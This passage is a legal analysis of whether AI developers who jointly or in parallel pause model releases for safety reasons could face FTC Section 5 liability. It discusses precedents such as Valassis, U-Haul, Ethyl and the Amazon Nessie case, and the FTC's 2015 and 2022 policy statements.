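Amazon asked the court to dismiss the count, arguing that the FTC could not use Section 5 to condemn conduct that was lawful under "well forged" Sherman Act doctrine. The phrase "well forged" echoes *Boise Cascade*. In a March 2024 brief, Amazon (2024) added that no court had ever declared conduct an unfair method of competition in the first instance when it was lawful under the Sherman Act, because Congress had given judges "no administrable standards" for doing so. JD Supra's *Judge Cuts Unrevealed Slice of FTC's Amazon Case, But a Lot Remains* reports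 that Amazon also considered the FTC's case inconsistent, because the agency was attacking it both for matching rivals' lowest prices too often and for not matching them often enough.

On September 30, 2024, Judge John Chun let the Nessie count proceed in the *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate*. The law firm BCLP, in *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts*, calls this the first standalone Section 5 claim that a federal court has upheld in more than 40 years. "Upheld" overstates the ruling, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, and the FTC still has to prove what Nessie did.

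In April 2025 the court ruled that the FTC could bring the Amazon case in federal court without first holding an in-house hearing, Law360 reported. The trial is scheduled to start on March 29, 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). The court will decide whether Amazon broke the law before it considers remedies. Amazon says it no longer uses Nessie. The FTC alleges that the company could turn it back on and considered doing so as recently as 2022, according to The Seattle Times' *Amazon will face FTC antitrust allegations in court, judge rules* (2024).

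The ruling shows that a judge today will take a standalone claim seriously even where the FTC alleges no agreement. But Nessie is easier to challenge than most AI pauses. The Seattle court has to follow *Boise Cascade*, and the alleged $1 billion is the kind of effect on prices that the FTC failed to prove against the plywood companies.

For an AI developer, much would depend on why it held back a model. Suppose Alder delays a finished model because it predicts that Birch will then delay too, and that both can keep charging high prices for their existing models. That would look a lot like Nessie. Alder would be in a much better position if its model had failed a safety test and it would have delayed the release regardless of what Birch did.

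### The dispute over the limits of Section 5

Few dispute that the words "unfair methods of competition" are broad. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Keppel* that Congress could easily have limited Section 5 to Sherman Act violations if it had wanted to. The textual dispute is over the word "competition". Ferguson argues that *Raladam* conclusively required the FTC to show an injury to competition, and that Congress addressed other harms to consumers in 1938 by adding the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. But in *Sperry & Hutchinson* the Court wrote that *Keppel* had displaced *Raladam*, and that unfair competitive practices need not have the kind of consequences that antitrust law addresses. Ferguson's position is more cautious than that precedent and would require the FTC to prove that a pause had harmed competition as well as disappointed customers.

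Few dispute that Congress meant "unfair methods of competition" to go beyond the Sherman Act. Even the Chamber of Commerce, which wants narrow enforcement, accepts that people understood the phrase this way in 1914. It objects that a broad power still needs boundaries. Under the Constitution, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power, and the Chamber argues that Section 5 would be invalid if the FTC could condemn whatever it disliked.

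Khan and the Chamber disagree mainly about what the courts did in the 1980s. Khan argues that the FTC lost its three cases because it lacked evidence, and that none of the rulings narrowed Section 5. The Chamber reads the rulings as requiring clear criteria, so that companies can tell in advance what is lawful and the FTC cannot simply make up the rules.

Khan's account fits *Boise Cascade* fairly well, because that court spent most of its opinion on gaps in the FTC's proof. But it does not fit *Official Airline Guides*, where the Second Circuit accepted the FTC's findings of fact and rejected its legal theory because the theory had no sensible stopping point. So at least one of the losses limited the FTC's power itself, and better evidence would not have changed the result.

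A supporter of the wide reading can still make a strong case. The Supreme Court has never overruled *Brown Shoe* or *Sperry & Hutchinson*, and appeals courts have no authority to do so. In 1986, after all three defeats, the Supreme Court repeated in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* that unfairness covers more than violations of the antitrust laws. Congress would have achieved little by writing a separate ban if Section 5 only duplicated the Sherman Act. The legislators of 1914 also expected business conduct to change, and a pricing algorithm can now produce the results of a cartel without competitors ever talking to each other.

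The best case for the narrow reading starts from what the courts actually decided. In *Motion Picture Advertising* the Court thought the contracts fell under the Sherman Act anyway. In *Sperry & Hutchinson* the FTC lost its order. In the dentists' case the FTC had found a conspiracy that violated the Sherman Act, so the remark about a wider power did not affect the outcome. *Brown Shoe* is the hardest precedent for this side, but it dates from a period when the Supreme Court condemned many practices with little inquiry into their economic effects. Since the 1970s the Court has usually asked for evidence of those effects. *What Does the New Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Mean for Antitrust?* (Bolema, 2023) similarly contrasts older decisions that deferred to the FTC with newer ones that gave it little deference. The Supreme Court has since told judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

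The narrow reading is probably the better guide to what an appeals court would do today. Under Supreme Court precedent, the FTC does have a standalone power. But to use it, the FTC would probably need to connect the conduct to a recognised antitrust concern, such as collusion, and offer a rule that companies could follow. It would also need evidence of a bad purpose or a real effect. A judgment against Amazon in the Nessie case would strengthen the FTC's position considerably if it survived an appeal.

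### What this means for a restraint with no price element

AI developers who paused for safety might keep selling their current models on the same terms and not release better ones. Leaving prices unchanged would not put them outside Section 5 on either reading. The orders in *Motion Picture Advertising* and *Brown Shoe* concerned buyers' and competitors' access to a market, and neither case involved an agreement on prices. The choice of reading hardly matters for a signed pause, because the FTC would not need the wider power to challenge it.

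The two readings differ most on a parallel pause. On the wide reading, the FTC could argue that customers had lost the benefit of rivalry over better models, and that the combined effect of several pauses conflicted with the policy of the antitrust laws. It might not have to measure the loss. On the narrow reading, it would have to prove collusion or an actual effect on competition, and an actual effect would be difficult to prove without prices to examine, which the plywood case had. To show how much a pause harmed customers, the FTC would have to establish when each developer would otherwise have released its model, how good the model would have been and whether it would have been safe to sell. It could also look for indirect effects on price, for example if developers normally cut the price of an old model when its successor came out.

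A public offer to pause is risky under both readings. The Chamber describes invitations to collude as perhaps "the clearest and most widely accepted example" of a standalone violation. Existing cases mostly concern ordinary commercial terms such as prices, so a developer could argue that a conditional safety commitment is different. But an offer to restrict output if a rival does the same is close enough to those cases that the FTC would not need a novel theory.

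An audited release condition could raise the issue if each developer signed a separate contract with the same evaluator and never dealt with the others. The FTC might then compare the contracts to those in *Motion Picture Advertising* and judge their combined effect. On the narrow reading, the FTC would have to show more, perhaps that each developer signed only because it knew the others would, or that the contracts kept a useful model off the market without good reason.

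*Sperry & Hutchinson* could also help the developers. If fairness includes public values beyond antitrust law, they can argue that preventing a catastrophe is one of those values. If the FTC relied on this broad reading to challenge a pause, it would struggle to argue in the same case that only competition matters.

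## The 2022 policy statement and how a joint pause fares under it

In November 2022 the FTC adopted the broad reading of Section 5 as its official policy. The Commission said in a policy statement that it could establish a violation without much of the evidence that Sherman Act cases usually require. Under that statement, a signed agreement to pause would almost certainly be an unfair method of competition, and a clear public offer to pause probably would be too. The statement appears to be still in force, but courts do not have to follow it and the commissioners can vote to drop it.

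### The 2015 statement and its withdrawal

For its first hundred years the FTC published no general account of what it considered an unfair method of competition. In August 2015 four of the five commissioners approved one. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on the Issuance of Enforcement Principles* explained that it would guide the agency's use of its standalone authority. The new policy filled a single page. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce quotes its three principles, which come to this:

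- The FTC would aim to promote consumer welfare, meaning what customers gain from competition, such as lower prices and better products.
- It would use a test similar to the rule of reason. It would challenge conduct that harmed competition or was likely to, and would take efficiencies and business reasons into account.
- It would be less likely to bring a standalone claim if the Sherman Act or the Clayton Act could deal with the harm.

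Under these principles, the FTC would have had little reason to bring a standalone claim against a signed pause, because the Sherman Act already covers agreements between rivals. To challenge a public offer to pause, the FTC would have had to show likely harm to competition, and the developer could have cited its business reasons in defense.

Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented. She supported the policy's basic principles but thought it too vague to help anyone. She asked how a framework "similar to the rule of reason" differed from the rule of reason itself, and complained that the FTC had given no examples of lawful and unlawful conduct.

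Khan objected instead that the 2015 policy made Section 5 "essentially coterminous with the Sherman Act". On July 1, 2021, less than a month after she became chair, the Commission voted three to two to rescind it. The FTC announced that the majority considered the policy shortsighted and blamed it for prolonging the agency's failure to pursue unfair methods of competition.

Khan's description goes a little too far. In 2015 the FTC had also claimed power over conduct that could violate the antitrust laws "if allowed to mature or complete", and an invitation to collude fits those words well. The Chamber's footnotes list three invitation-to-collude complaints dated between December 2015 and August 2016, although the Chamber writes that the FTC brought no standalone case relying on the 2015 policy. A public offer to pause would therefore have carried some risk even under the narrower 2015 policy.

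### How the 2022 test works

The Commission approved the new statement on November 10, 2022, by three votes to one. According to Khan, it draws on about 180 judicial opinions, including some in cases that the FTC lost. The Chamber reprints a summary of the test by Christine Wilson, the commissioner who voted against it. The test has four parts:

1. **Method of competition.** The conduct has to be something that a company does in the market, and it has to bear on competition.
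2. **Unfair character.** The FTC asks whether the conduct is coercive, exploitative, collusive, abusive, deceptive or predatory, or uses economic power in a similar way. Conduct that is "otherwise restrictive or exclusionary" can also qualify.
3. **Tendency to harm competitive conditions.** The FTC asks whether the conduct tends to make competition worse for consumers, workers or other market participants.
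4. **Justification.** If the FTC has made out its case on the other parts, the company can try to justify what it did.

The FTC uses a sliding scale, so the more obviously unfair the conduct is, the less evidence the FTC needs that it tends to harm competition. If the conduct does not look unfair in itself, the FTC has to look more closely at the market.

The two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, can show how the test applies to a signed pause and to a public offer from Alder.

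### Whether a pause is a method of competition

The FTC distinguishes a company's conduct from market conditions that the company did not create, such as high barriers to entry. A chip shortage that forced Alder and Birch to slow down would be a market condition, but a contract to slow down is conduct. The contract also bears directly on competition, because AI developers compete largely by releasing better models sooner than their rivals. The FTC would easily satisfy this part of the test in a case about a signed pause.

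Alder could mount a stronger defense of its public offer by arguing that it was taking part in a public policy debate. That argument would be good for an essay that only asked Congress to pass a law, but it is weaker when a company tells its rivals what it will do with its own products if they do the same. The FTC says even an indirect connection with competition is enough, and an offer to cut output has a fairly direct one.

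Conduct is unfair only if it also goes beyond "competition on the merits", which includes selling a better product, investing in research and advertising truthfully. A developer that takes three extra months to make its own model safer is competing on the merits, because a safer model is a better product. Getting a rival to promise to wait too does not improve either company's model.

When it announced the policy, the FTC described unfair methods as tactics that "seek to gain an advantage" without competing on the merits. The developers could counter that pausing gives them no obvious advantage, since they give up sales. The FTC could reply that each developer gains protection from being overtaken by the other. Anthropic's worry that a lone pause would only change which lab is in front would support that reply.

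### Whether a pause looks unfair in itself

The word "collusive" fits a signed pause, because antitrust lawyers ordinarily use it for an agreement between competitors to limit supply, even an open one. Alder and Birch might object that the word suggests a secret scheme for profit, whereas they published their contract and expected to lose money. This objection would probably fail. If it succeeded, the FTC could still call the contract restrictive, but it would then need more evidence about the market.

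Whether the pause is also coercive depends on how the developers treat outsiders. A penalty that Alder and Birch both accepted for restarting early would not usually count as coercion. But if a third developer, Cedar, refused to join, and Alder and Birch persuaded a cloud provider to deny it computing power, the FTC could call the pause coercive and exclusionary as well, and Cedar would probably be willing to testify.

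The public offer is harder to classify. If Birch ignores it, the two companies have not colluded. However, the FTC lists invitations to collude among its examples of unfair methods of competition, so it would probably treat a clear offer as unfair in itself.

The dispute would then be about what Alder had said. "We will stop training if Birch stops" is an offer. Anthropic's June statement is closer to a prediction, and a request for the government to organise a pause is lobbying. The less an announcement resembles a plain offer, the more evidence the FTC needs that the announcement tends to harm competition.

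### Whether a pause tends to harm competition

The harms that concern the FTC include higher prices, lower output, less choice and less innovation. A signed pause reduces output and delays innovation by design, so the FTC should easily meet this part of the test too.

The FTC also says that it does not have to prove:

- **Actual harm.** It could challenge the contract the day after Alder and Birch signed it, before either company had delayed a model.
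- **Market power.** It would not need to show that Alder and Birch were large enough to raise prices or keep customers waiting.
- **A defined market.** It would not need to establish which products compete with the developers' models.
- **Harm from one company's conduct alone.** It could add up the effects of similar conduct by several companies.

Under the 2022 policy statement, the FTC could skip defining the market if it had other evidence that Alder and Birch's pause tended to harm competition. In a rule of reason case, by contrast, the two sides' economists might argue for months about whether a coding assistant competes with a general chatbot, or whether models that people can download and run themselves compete with paid services. A wider market would make Alder and Birch look smaller and their pause less harmful.

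The FTC's freedom to consider several companies' conduct together matters most for a parallel pause, though the agency would still have to explain what was unfair about the separate delays.

Market share and the length of the pause still matter. If Alder and Birch supply 80% of the advanced models that businesses buy and stop for a year, customers would have few alternatives, and the tendency to harm competition would be plain. If they supply 4% and stop for two weeks to repair a flaw that both their models share, most customers would not notice. The FTC could condemn the short pause too, because it needs little evidence of a tendency to harm when an agreement is collusive in itself, but it would struggle to persuade a judge that the case was worth bringing.

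Wilson went further and argued that once the FTC labels conduct unfair on its face, the question of harm becomes "essentially irrelevant". That overstates the written policy, under which the conduct still "must tend" to affect competition negatively. The difference matters little for a signed pause, because the contract's purpose is to cut output.

A public offer that nobody has accepted has not reduced anyone's output. The FTC would have to argue from what would happen if Birch said yes, and the answer would turn on facts such as these:

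- how much of the market Alder and Birch supply;
- how long the proposed pause would last;
- how many other developers would also have to agree;
- whether the developers have any way of checking on one another.

The last of these helps Anthropic, because no rival could accept its June offer until someone had built verification systems. But any harm to competition becomes less remote as rivals admit outside evaluators.

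### How the FTC treats justifications

The FTC lets a company defend conduct that meets the other parts of the test, but makes it difficult. In Wilson's summary, the FTC will not carry out "a net efficiencies test or a numerical cost benefit analysis", and the more unfair or harmful the conduct looks, the less likely it is that any justification will succeed. The company has to show that:

- the law recognises this kind of justification;
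- the justification is genuine and not a pretext;
- the restriction is narrowly tailored, so that it limits competition as little as possible;
- the benefits go to market participants other than the company itself, and arise in the same market as the harm.

Whether antitrust law recognises safety as a justification is a separate question. If it does, the developers could use internal records to prove that their reasons were genuine. Test results that alarmed both companies' engineers before any talks began would be good evidence. The FTC would be more suspicious if Alder had proposed the pause a week after Birch released a better model.

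Whether a pause is narrowly tailored depends on its terms. The contract between Alder and Birch is fairly well tailored, because it applies only once a model can design its successor and ends when an agreed panel finds the safeguards good enough. An open-ended halt to all training would be poorly tailored, since it would also stop work on models that nobody considered dangerous.

The requirement that benefits arise in the same market as the harm may be the hardest to meet. A pause harms the customers of AI companies, whereas preventing a catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who have never bought a model. Alder and Birch could try to describe the benefit as a safer product for their own customers. This would be convincing if the model tended to leak its users' data, but less so if the danger was that it would break into strangers' computers. Wilson also pointed out that the company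 has to show benefits in the same market as the harm, but the FTC does not have to define a market to find the harm. Alder and Birch might therefore not know in which market they had to show benefits.

In the policy statement, the FTC accepts that benefits, like harms, may be impossible to quantify. This would help the developers, who would not have to put a number on the probability of a catastrophe.

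A public offer is hard to justify because announcing it has not made anything safer. Alder is still training its model, and any benefit would come from the pause that might follow. The FTC could also say that Alder could have taken its proposal to the government, which would have been less restrictive.

### Wilson's dissent and Khan's reply

Wilson, a Republican, argued that the policy gave the FTC a freewheeling power to ban conduct according to the "whims and political agendas" of whoever was in office. She compared the statement to the work of an academic "who dreams of banning unpopular conduct and remaking the economy". She objected that the majority had abandoned the rule of reason and rejected consumer welfare as the aim of enforcement, and she said a company accused of unfairness would have little recourse.

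Khan responded in a statement joined by the other two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. She argued that courts had developed the rule of reason and the consumer welfare standard in Sherman Act cases, and that no precedent supported applying them wholesale to standalone Section 5 claims. She wrote that importing them because the commissioners preferred them would "reflect an agency gone rogue".

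Khan also denied that the policy lacked limits. She pointed to the definitions of "methods of competition", "unfair" and the tendency to harm competition, and to the FTC's account of which justifications it would consider. The policy contained no closed list of banned practices because Congress had rejected such a list in 1914.

She added that the rule of reason is not very predictable either. In a 2013 dissent that she quotes, Chief Justice Roberts called it "unruly" and wished "good luck to the district courts" that had to apply it to patent settlements. In 2007, Justice Breyer asked how easily courts could identify agreements whose benefits were likely to outweigh their harms, and answered "not very easily".

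Wilson and Khan's disagreement has little practical effect on a signed pause, because the FTC does not need a standalone claim to challenge one. Khan has a point about predictability, because developers who got a rule of reason trial would struggle to predict how a judge would weigh a delayed product against a reduced risk of disaster.

Wilson's criticism is stronger when the developers have not agreed on anything. Suppose Alder and Birch attend the same conference, and then each adopts the same published safety standard and delays a model as a result, without promising the other anything. The FTC might call this "otherwise restrictive" or might see two companies making sensible decisions, and their lawyers could not reliably predict which from Khan's definitions.

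### The Chamber of Commerce's critique

The Chamber's April 2026 paper repeats many of Wilson's objections and adds some about the courts. The Chamber argues that the FTC still had not supplied the clear criteria that appeals courts wanted in the early 1980s, and had instead offered "mostly subjective adjectives" and a list of examples that the FTC said was incomplete.

The Chamber also considers the legal support out of date. The FTC's statement opens by citing a dozen Supreme Court cases for its broad view of Section 5, all but one at least 50 years old. Some of the examples also go further than the cited cases support. The FTC says it can use Section 5 against mergers and joint ventures that tend to "ripen into" antitrust violations, and cites a case about a Yamaha joint venture. The Chamber replies that the FTC decided that case under the Clayton Act and that the appeals court affirmed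 on the same basis.

Khan blamed the FTC's defeats in the 1980s on weak evidence and did not think the agency had a legal defect to fix. In 2022 the FTC claimed that Congress intended courts to defer to it as an expert agency, and Khan cited a 1968 Supreme Court remark that its decisions deserve "great weight". But in 2024 the Supreme Court gave the Chamber an argument Khan could not have anticipated, when it told judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* to use their own judgment about what a statute allows an agency to do.

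This is probably the most damaging point, but it does not settle the matter. The Court also recognised in *Loper Bright* that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion to fill in a broad term, and the FTC could argue that "unfair methods of competition" is such a term. A judge would still decide how much discretion Congress had given. If Alder and Birch challenged an FTC order, they could argue that the FTC's sliding scale was merely its opinion.

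The Chamber would prefer that the FTC issue guidance on one practice at a time rather than return to the 2015 policy, which the Chamber thinks gave businesses little clarity. The FTC would name a practice it intended to challenge, explain its legal and economic reasons, describe the market conditions that concerned it and ask for public comment. A developer could learn from such guidance whether a conditional announcement like Anthropic's counts as an invitation to collude, which is unclear under the 2022 policy.

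### Whether the statement is still in force

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not seem to have withdrawn or replaced the 2022 policy statement. In April the Chamber described the statement as "still in effect" and found this remarkable, because it did not think the current commissioners agreed with it. No sign of a withdrawal has appeared since. Sean Heather of the Chamber has urged the FTC to revoke the statement, calling that the next step in cleaning up after Khan.

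The commissioners could rescind the 2022 policy statement quickly. In September 2026 they rescinded a 2021 policy statement on data breaches by health apps in a single paragraph, titled *Rescission of Policy Statement*. The Commission said that the old statement had brought little benefit and that a later rule had superseded it. It added that withdrawal would advance President Trump's deregulatory agenda and its own policy of avoiding unnecessary guidance, and it called each reason sufficient by itself. The reasons about deregulation and unnecessary guidance would apply equally well to the 2022 statement.

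The FTC has not explained why it has left the statement in place. It may have other priorities, or some commissioners may want to keep a broad standalone power. In September, Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority* reported that Commissioner Mark Meador had set out an ambitious plan for using that power. But Meador could favour standalone claims without accepting Khan's test for them.

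The 2022 statement does not bind courts. It describes how the FTC intends to use its power, but judges apply Section 5 and the precedents on it. When the FTC rescinded the health-app statement, it wrote that guidance "generally creates neither substantive rights nor binding obligations". To defend an order against Alder on appeal, the FTC would therefore have to show that Alder had violated the statute, not just that it had failed the 2022 test. A Ninth Circuit panel, for example, could follow *Boise Cascade* and require evidence that the FTC had said it did not need.

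Alder also could not safely rely on the 2022 policy statement or on its withdrawal. The 2015 policy survived the change of president in 2017, but after the change in 2021 a new majority removed it simply by voting to do so. If the current commissioners dropped the 2022 statement, a later majority could adopt something similar, and the text of Section 5 would have stayed the same throughout.

Withdrawing the 2022 statement would hardly change the legal position of a signed pause. It would help a developer that made a public offer only a little, since the FTC was bringing invitation-to-collude cases long before 2022. Developers that had paused separately, or had signed separate contracts with the same evaluator, would gain the most, because a case against them would depend most on the statement's claims that the FTC can add up several companies' conduct and call the result "restrictive" without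 proving an agreement.

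## Agreement, invitation and parallel conduct

Which law applies to a joint pause depends on what connects the developers' decisions. There are three possibilities:

- An agreement to restrain trade, whether written, spoken or implied, falls under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and therefore under Section 5 too.
- An invitation to collude falls outside Section 1 if nobody accepts it, but the FTC has long treated it as a violation of Section 5.
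- Parallel conduct without any commitment does not violate Section 1. It might violate Section 5 in unusual cases, but appeals courts have so far sided with the companies.

Based on the public record, the September 2026 exchange between AI executives was probably not an agreement to slow down. The FTC could more plausibly call it an invitation to agree, though Anthropic's June offer fits that description better.

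### What counts as an agreement

Companies can form an agreement without a signature, a meeting or even a reply. The Supreme Court looks for a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", which a plaintiff can prove with circumstantial evidence. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent a letter to eight film distributors, and each copy named all eight as recipients. The operator wanted them to set a minimum ticket price for cheaper cinemas and to keep their best films out of double bills. The distributors largely complied, though the government had no direct evidence that they had discussed the letter with one another. The Court held that they had conspired, because each knew that the others had received the same proposal and that the plan would work only if they all cooperated.

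A public proposal to pause could have the same effect. Suppose Alder publishes a plan under which every leading developer stops at a certain level of capability, and they all then do so. A court might infer an agreement even if none of them had replied to Alder.

Companies are allowed to watch their rivals and react to them. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court described how a few large companies can keep prices high by recognising their shared interests, and called this "not in itself unlawful". Courts therefore ask for a "plus factor", which is evidence that points to a common plan rather than separate decisions. One well-known plus factor is conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same.

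This is awkward for AI developers because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, as Anthropic has publicly acknowledged. If Anthropic and its competitors all paused, a plaintiff could quote that acknowledgement to argue that none of them would have paused without some assurance that the others would too.

### Why the Sherman Act misses an offer nobody accepts

Section 1 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies, all of which need at least two willing participants. It does not ban attempts to form a conspiracy. If Alder offers to stop training and Birch ignores the offer, Alder has not violated Section 1, even though it tried to form an illegal agreement.

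Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which bans monopolisation and attempts to monopolise, sometimes covers an offer that a rival does not accept. In 1982 the president of American Airlines telephoned the president of Braniff, a rival at its Dallas hub, and proposed that both raise their fares by 20%. Braniff's president recorded the call and did not accept. A federal appeals court held in 1984 that the proposal could be attempted monopolisation. As the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out, Section 2 covers such an offer only if acceptance would have given the companies joint monopoly control of a market. An offer to every leading AI developer might meet that condition, but the plaintiff would also have to prove that the company making the offer intended to monopolise, which would be difficult if the company was sincerely motivated by safety.

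The FTC relies on Section 5 for most unaccepted offers to collude. It settled six such cases between 1992 and 2000, mostly about private conversations over prices. One of them, *Stone Container* (1998), also concerned output. The FTC alleged that Stone Container, which made the heavy paper used in cardboard boxes, had told competitors privately and publicly that it would idle its own mills to support an industry-wide price rise.

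### Valassis and the earnings call

Valassis published booklets of discount coupons, which newspapers delivered on Sundays. It had only one American competitor, News America Marketing, and until 2001 each had about half the market. In June 2001 Valassis raised its minimum price by 5%, from $6 to $6.30 for a full page in a thousand booklets. News America did not follow and took some of Valassis's customers. Valassis dropped the increase in February 2002 and tried to win back its share. By 2004 the price had fallen below $5.

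The complaint, the FTC's *In the Matter of Valassis Communications, Inc* (2006), describes how Valassis then tried to end the price war. On July 22, 2004, its chief executive, Alan Schultz, opened a conference call with securities analysts. Anyone could listen online, and Valassis knew that News America would. Schultz announced that:

- Valassis would no longer try to regain half the market;
- it would charge whatever was necessary to keep its own customers;
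- it would quote News America's customers at least $6 a page, well above the going price;
- where the two companies shared a customer, it would fight only for its existing share;
- its cheaper offers to four News America customers would expire on August 1.

Schultz said he expected "concrete evidence" of News America's intentions soon. If News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers, he said, "then we will go back to our previous strategy".

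The FTC charged Valassis alone because it did not have the evidence to charge that News America had accepted its offer. The FTC's *Valassis Communications, Inc.; Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2006) gives three reasons for pursuing unaccepted offers. It can be hard to tell whether a rival has accepted. Even an offer that nobody accepts can help rivals coordinate, because it reveals what one of them wants. And the law can deter such offers with little harm, because they serve no legitimate business purpose.

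The FTC also decided that speaking in public is not a defense by itself. It thought the earnings call might have made the offer more credible to News America, because securities law forbids companies to mislead investors. But the FTC acknowledged that it had to avoid discouraging legitimate speech, and said that liability should depend on intent, likely effect and business justification. The details of how Valassis would treat shared customers and pending bids counted heavily against it, because analysts did not need or report them and only News America could use them.

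Valassis settled without admitting a violation. For 20 years, the order barred it from agreeing with a competing coupon publisher to fix prices, divide markets or allocate customers, and from inviting one to do so. Valassis could still negotiate with its customers, discuss its strategy with investors and make any disclosure that securities law required.

### U-Haul's private and public messages

In 2010 the FTC brought a similar case against U-Haul, the largest consumer truck rental company in the United States. U-Haul and its closest competitor, Budget, together accounted for more than 70% of one-way rentals, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of U-Haul International, Inc*. Budget's low prices had forced U-Haul to keep its own prices down.

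According to the FTC's *U-Haul International, Inc. and AMERCO; Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2010), U-Haul's chief executive, Edward Shoen, told regional managers in 2006 to raise their rates, inform Budget, and return to the old rates if Budget did not follow. The Los Angeles Times' *U-Haul settles U.S. claims it tried to fix prices* (2010) quotes a companywide memo in which Shoen wrote, "Either get below them or go up to a fair rate."

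Robert Magyar, U-Haul's manager for Tampa, telephoned Budget in October 2006 and contacted several of its local branches a year later. In an email, he told U-Haul's senior executives that he had encouraged Budget to raise its rates and added, "And they did."

Shoen later approached Budget publicly, on a February 7, 2008 earnings call that he knew Budget would monitor. He said that U-Haul had raised its rates and would wait a while longer for Budget to respond. He added that Budget could stay 3% to 5% cheaper, but that U-Haul would not let it gain market share.

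Despite Magyar's email, the FTC did not allege that Budget had agreed to anything. If it had concluded that the two companies had agreed, it would have referred the matter to the Justice Department for a criminal investigation. The *Statement of Chairman Leibowitz, Commissioner Kovacic, and Commissioner Rosch* (2010) called invitations to collude the "quintessential example" of conduct that the FTC should challenge under Section 5, and said the FTC did not have to prove either an agreement or an anticompetitive effect.

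The FTC added that less blatant conduct might also be illegal. It did not think it needed to define a market, show market power or prove that a company had communicated its terms precisely.

U-Haul's order also lasted 20 years. It banned collusion and invitations to collude, and barred the company from discussing rates with competitors, with an exception for legitimate market research. U-Haul also had to send the FTC unredacted copies of certain internal documents, because it had blacked out many of Shoen's most damaging sentences during the investigation.

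### How the two cases apply to a pause

Valassis and U-Haul settled, so no court reviewed either order or tested the FTC's theory in those cases. The closest test was *Liu v. Amerco* (2012), in which a customer sued U-Haul over the same events under a Massachusetts consumer protection law that follows Section 5. A federal appeals court let the suit go forward and accepted that Section 5 could cover an attempt to fix prices. The decision supports the FTC in an ordinary pricing case, but it gives little guidance on an offer that a company makes for safety reasons.

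The FTC would have some good arguments against Alder's offer to stop training if Birch stops. It defines an invitation to collude as a message that a company is ready to coordinate "on price or output", and training and releasing models is output. Alder's offer also has the same structure as Schultz's, with the company holding back if its rival does and otherwise continuing to compete. Even if Birch never replied, it would learn that it could slow down without losing its position.

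Alder's best defense would be that people other than Birch need the information. Customers, employees, investors and lawmakers have reason to want to know when a company thinks its technology has become too dangerous to develop. That makes a general statement about pausing easier to defend than Valassis's terms for pending bids. The defense would weaken if Alder announced that it would delay its next model by 90 days, let Birch release first and keep its existing customers, because those details would be far more useful to Birch than to the public.

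The number of competitors also matters. In *Valassis*, the FTC stressed that the market had long had only two sellers, so an invitation was likely to succeed. A pause among leading AI developers would need more companies to accept, and customers could switch to any that refused. An invitation to pause is therefore less dangerous to competition, but it could still be unlawful, since the FTC claims that it does not have to prove an effect.

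### Parallel conduct and the *Ethyl* case

The main court decision on parallel conduct under Section 5 is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *E.I. du Pont De Nemours & Co. v. F.T.C* (1984), which lawyers usually call *Ethyl*. It concerned lead compounds that refiners added to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Only four American companies made them. Du Pont and Ethyl together had about 72% of sales in 1974, and two smaller companies, PPG and Nalco, had the rest. Demand was collapsing because new cars needed unleaded petrol and the government had limited the use of lead.

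The FTC challenged three practices:

- All four companies quoted a single price that included delivery, so differences in freight costs did not show up in their prices.
- Du Pont and Ethyl told customers about price rises a few days earlier than the 30 days their contracts required.
- Du Pont and Ethyl promised each customer that no other customer would pay less, which made selective discounts expensive.

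The FTC did not allege any agreement. It argued that the practices helped keep prices uniform and high by making it easier for each company to predict the others' prices. It pointed to stable market shares, high profits and prices that rose despite spare capacity. The FTC accepted that each practice had a legitimate business purpose, but found that their combined effect on competition made them unfair. It ordered Du Pont and Ethyl to stop announcing price changes early, to drop the promise of equal prices and to offer customers a price that excluded delivery.

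The Second Circuit set the order aside. It worried that companies could not tell in advance what the FTC would consider unfair, and said they needed "an inkling as to what they can lawfully do". The FTC had allowed 30 days' notice of a price rise but condemned notice a few days longer, without showing that the extra days made any difference.

Where companies have no agreement, not even a tacit one, the court required "at least some indicia of oppressiveness". It gave two examples:

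1. evidence that the company had an anticompetitive intent or purpose;
2. "the absence of an independent legitimate business reason for its conduct".

The FTC had neither. Ethyl had adopted all three practices before 1948, when it had no competitors and so nobody to coordinate with. It began quoting delivered prices in 1937 because customers wanted them. The promise of equal prices assured small refiners that larger ones such as Texaco would not get a better deal, and early notice helped buyers plan.

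The court also thought the FTC had failed to prove that the practices harmed competition. Nalco gave discounts on more than 80% of its sales and PPG on more than a third, while Du Pont and Ethyl competed by offering free equipment and services. One of the three judges would have ruled against the FTC solely because its evidence was too weak, without deciding how far Section 5 reached when companies acted independently.

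*Ethyl* also helps explain why invitations to collude are easier to attack than parallel conduct. The FTC alleged that Schultz and Shoen were trying to bring about collusion and had no legitimate reason to say what they did. Those allegations would satisfy both of the court's examples.

### Whether safety is an independent reason

A developer that stops work on a dangerous model should have little trouble showing a legitimate business reason. If the model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, the developer could face lawsuits and lose customers. Under *Ethyl*, the developer would only need a genuine reason of its own and would not have to prove that the safety benefit outweighed the harm to competition.

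It is harder to decide whether that reason is independent. Suppose Alder stops because its model has failed a test, and Birch reads Alder's results, runs the same test and stops too. Both have acted on evidence about their own models. A third developer, Cedar, has been worried for months but has kept going for fear of falling behind. It stops once the other two have.

The FTC could argue that Cedar paused because its rivals had, since the danger alone had not stopped it before. Cedar could answer that its safety concern was always real, and that its rivals' pauses only made it commercially feasible to act on it. Cedar probably has the better argument if it made no promises and had no private contact with the others, since companies may respond to what their rivals do. But *Ethyl* does not settle the point, because the companies in that case had customs that long predated the alleged harm,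 whereas Cedar changed its behaviour because of its competitors.

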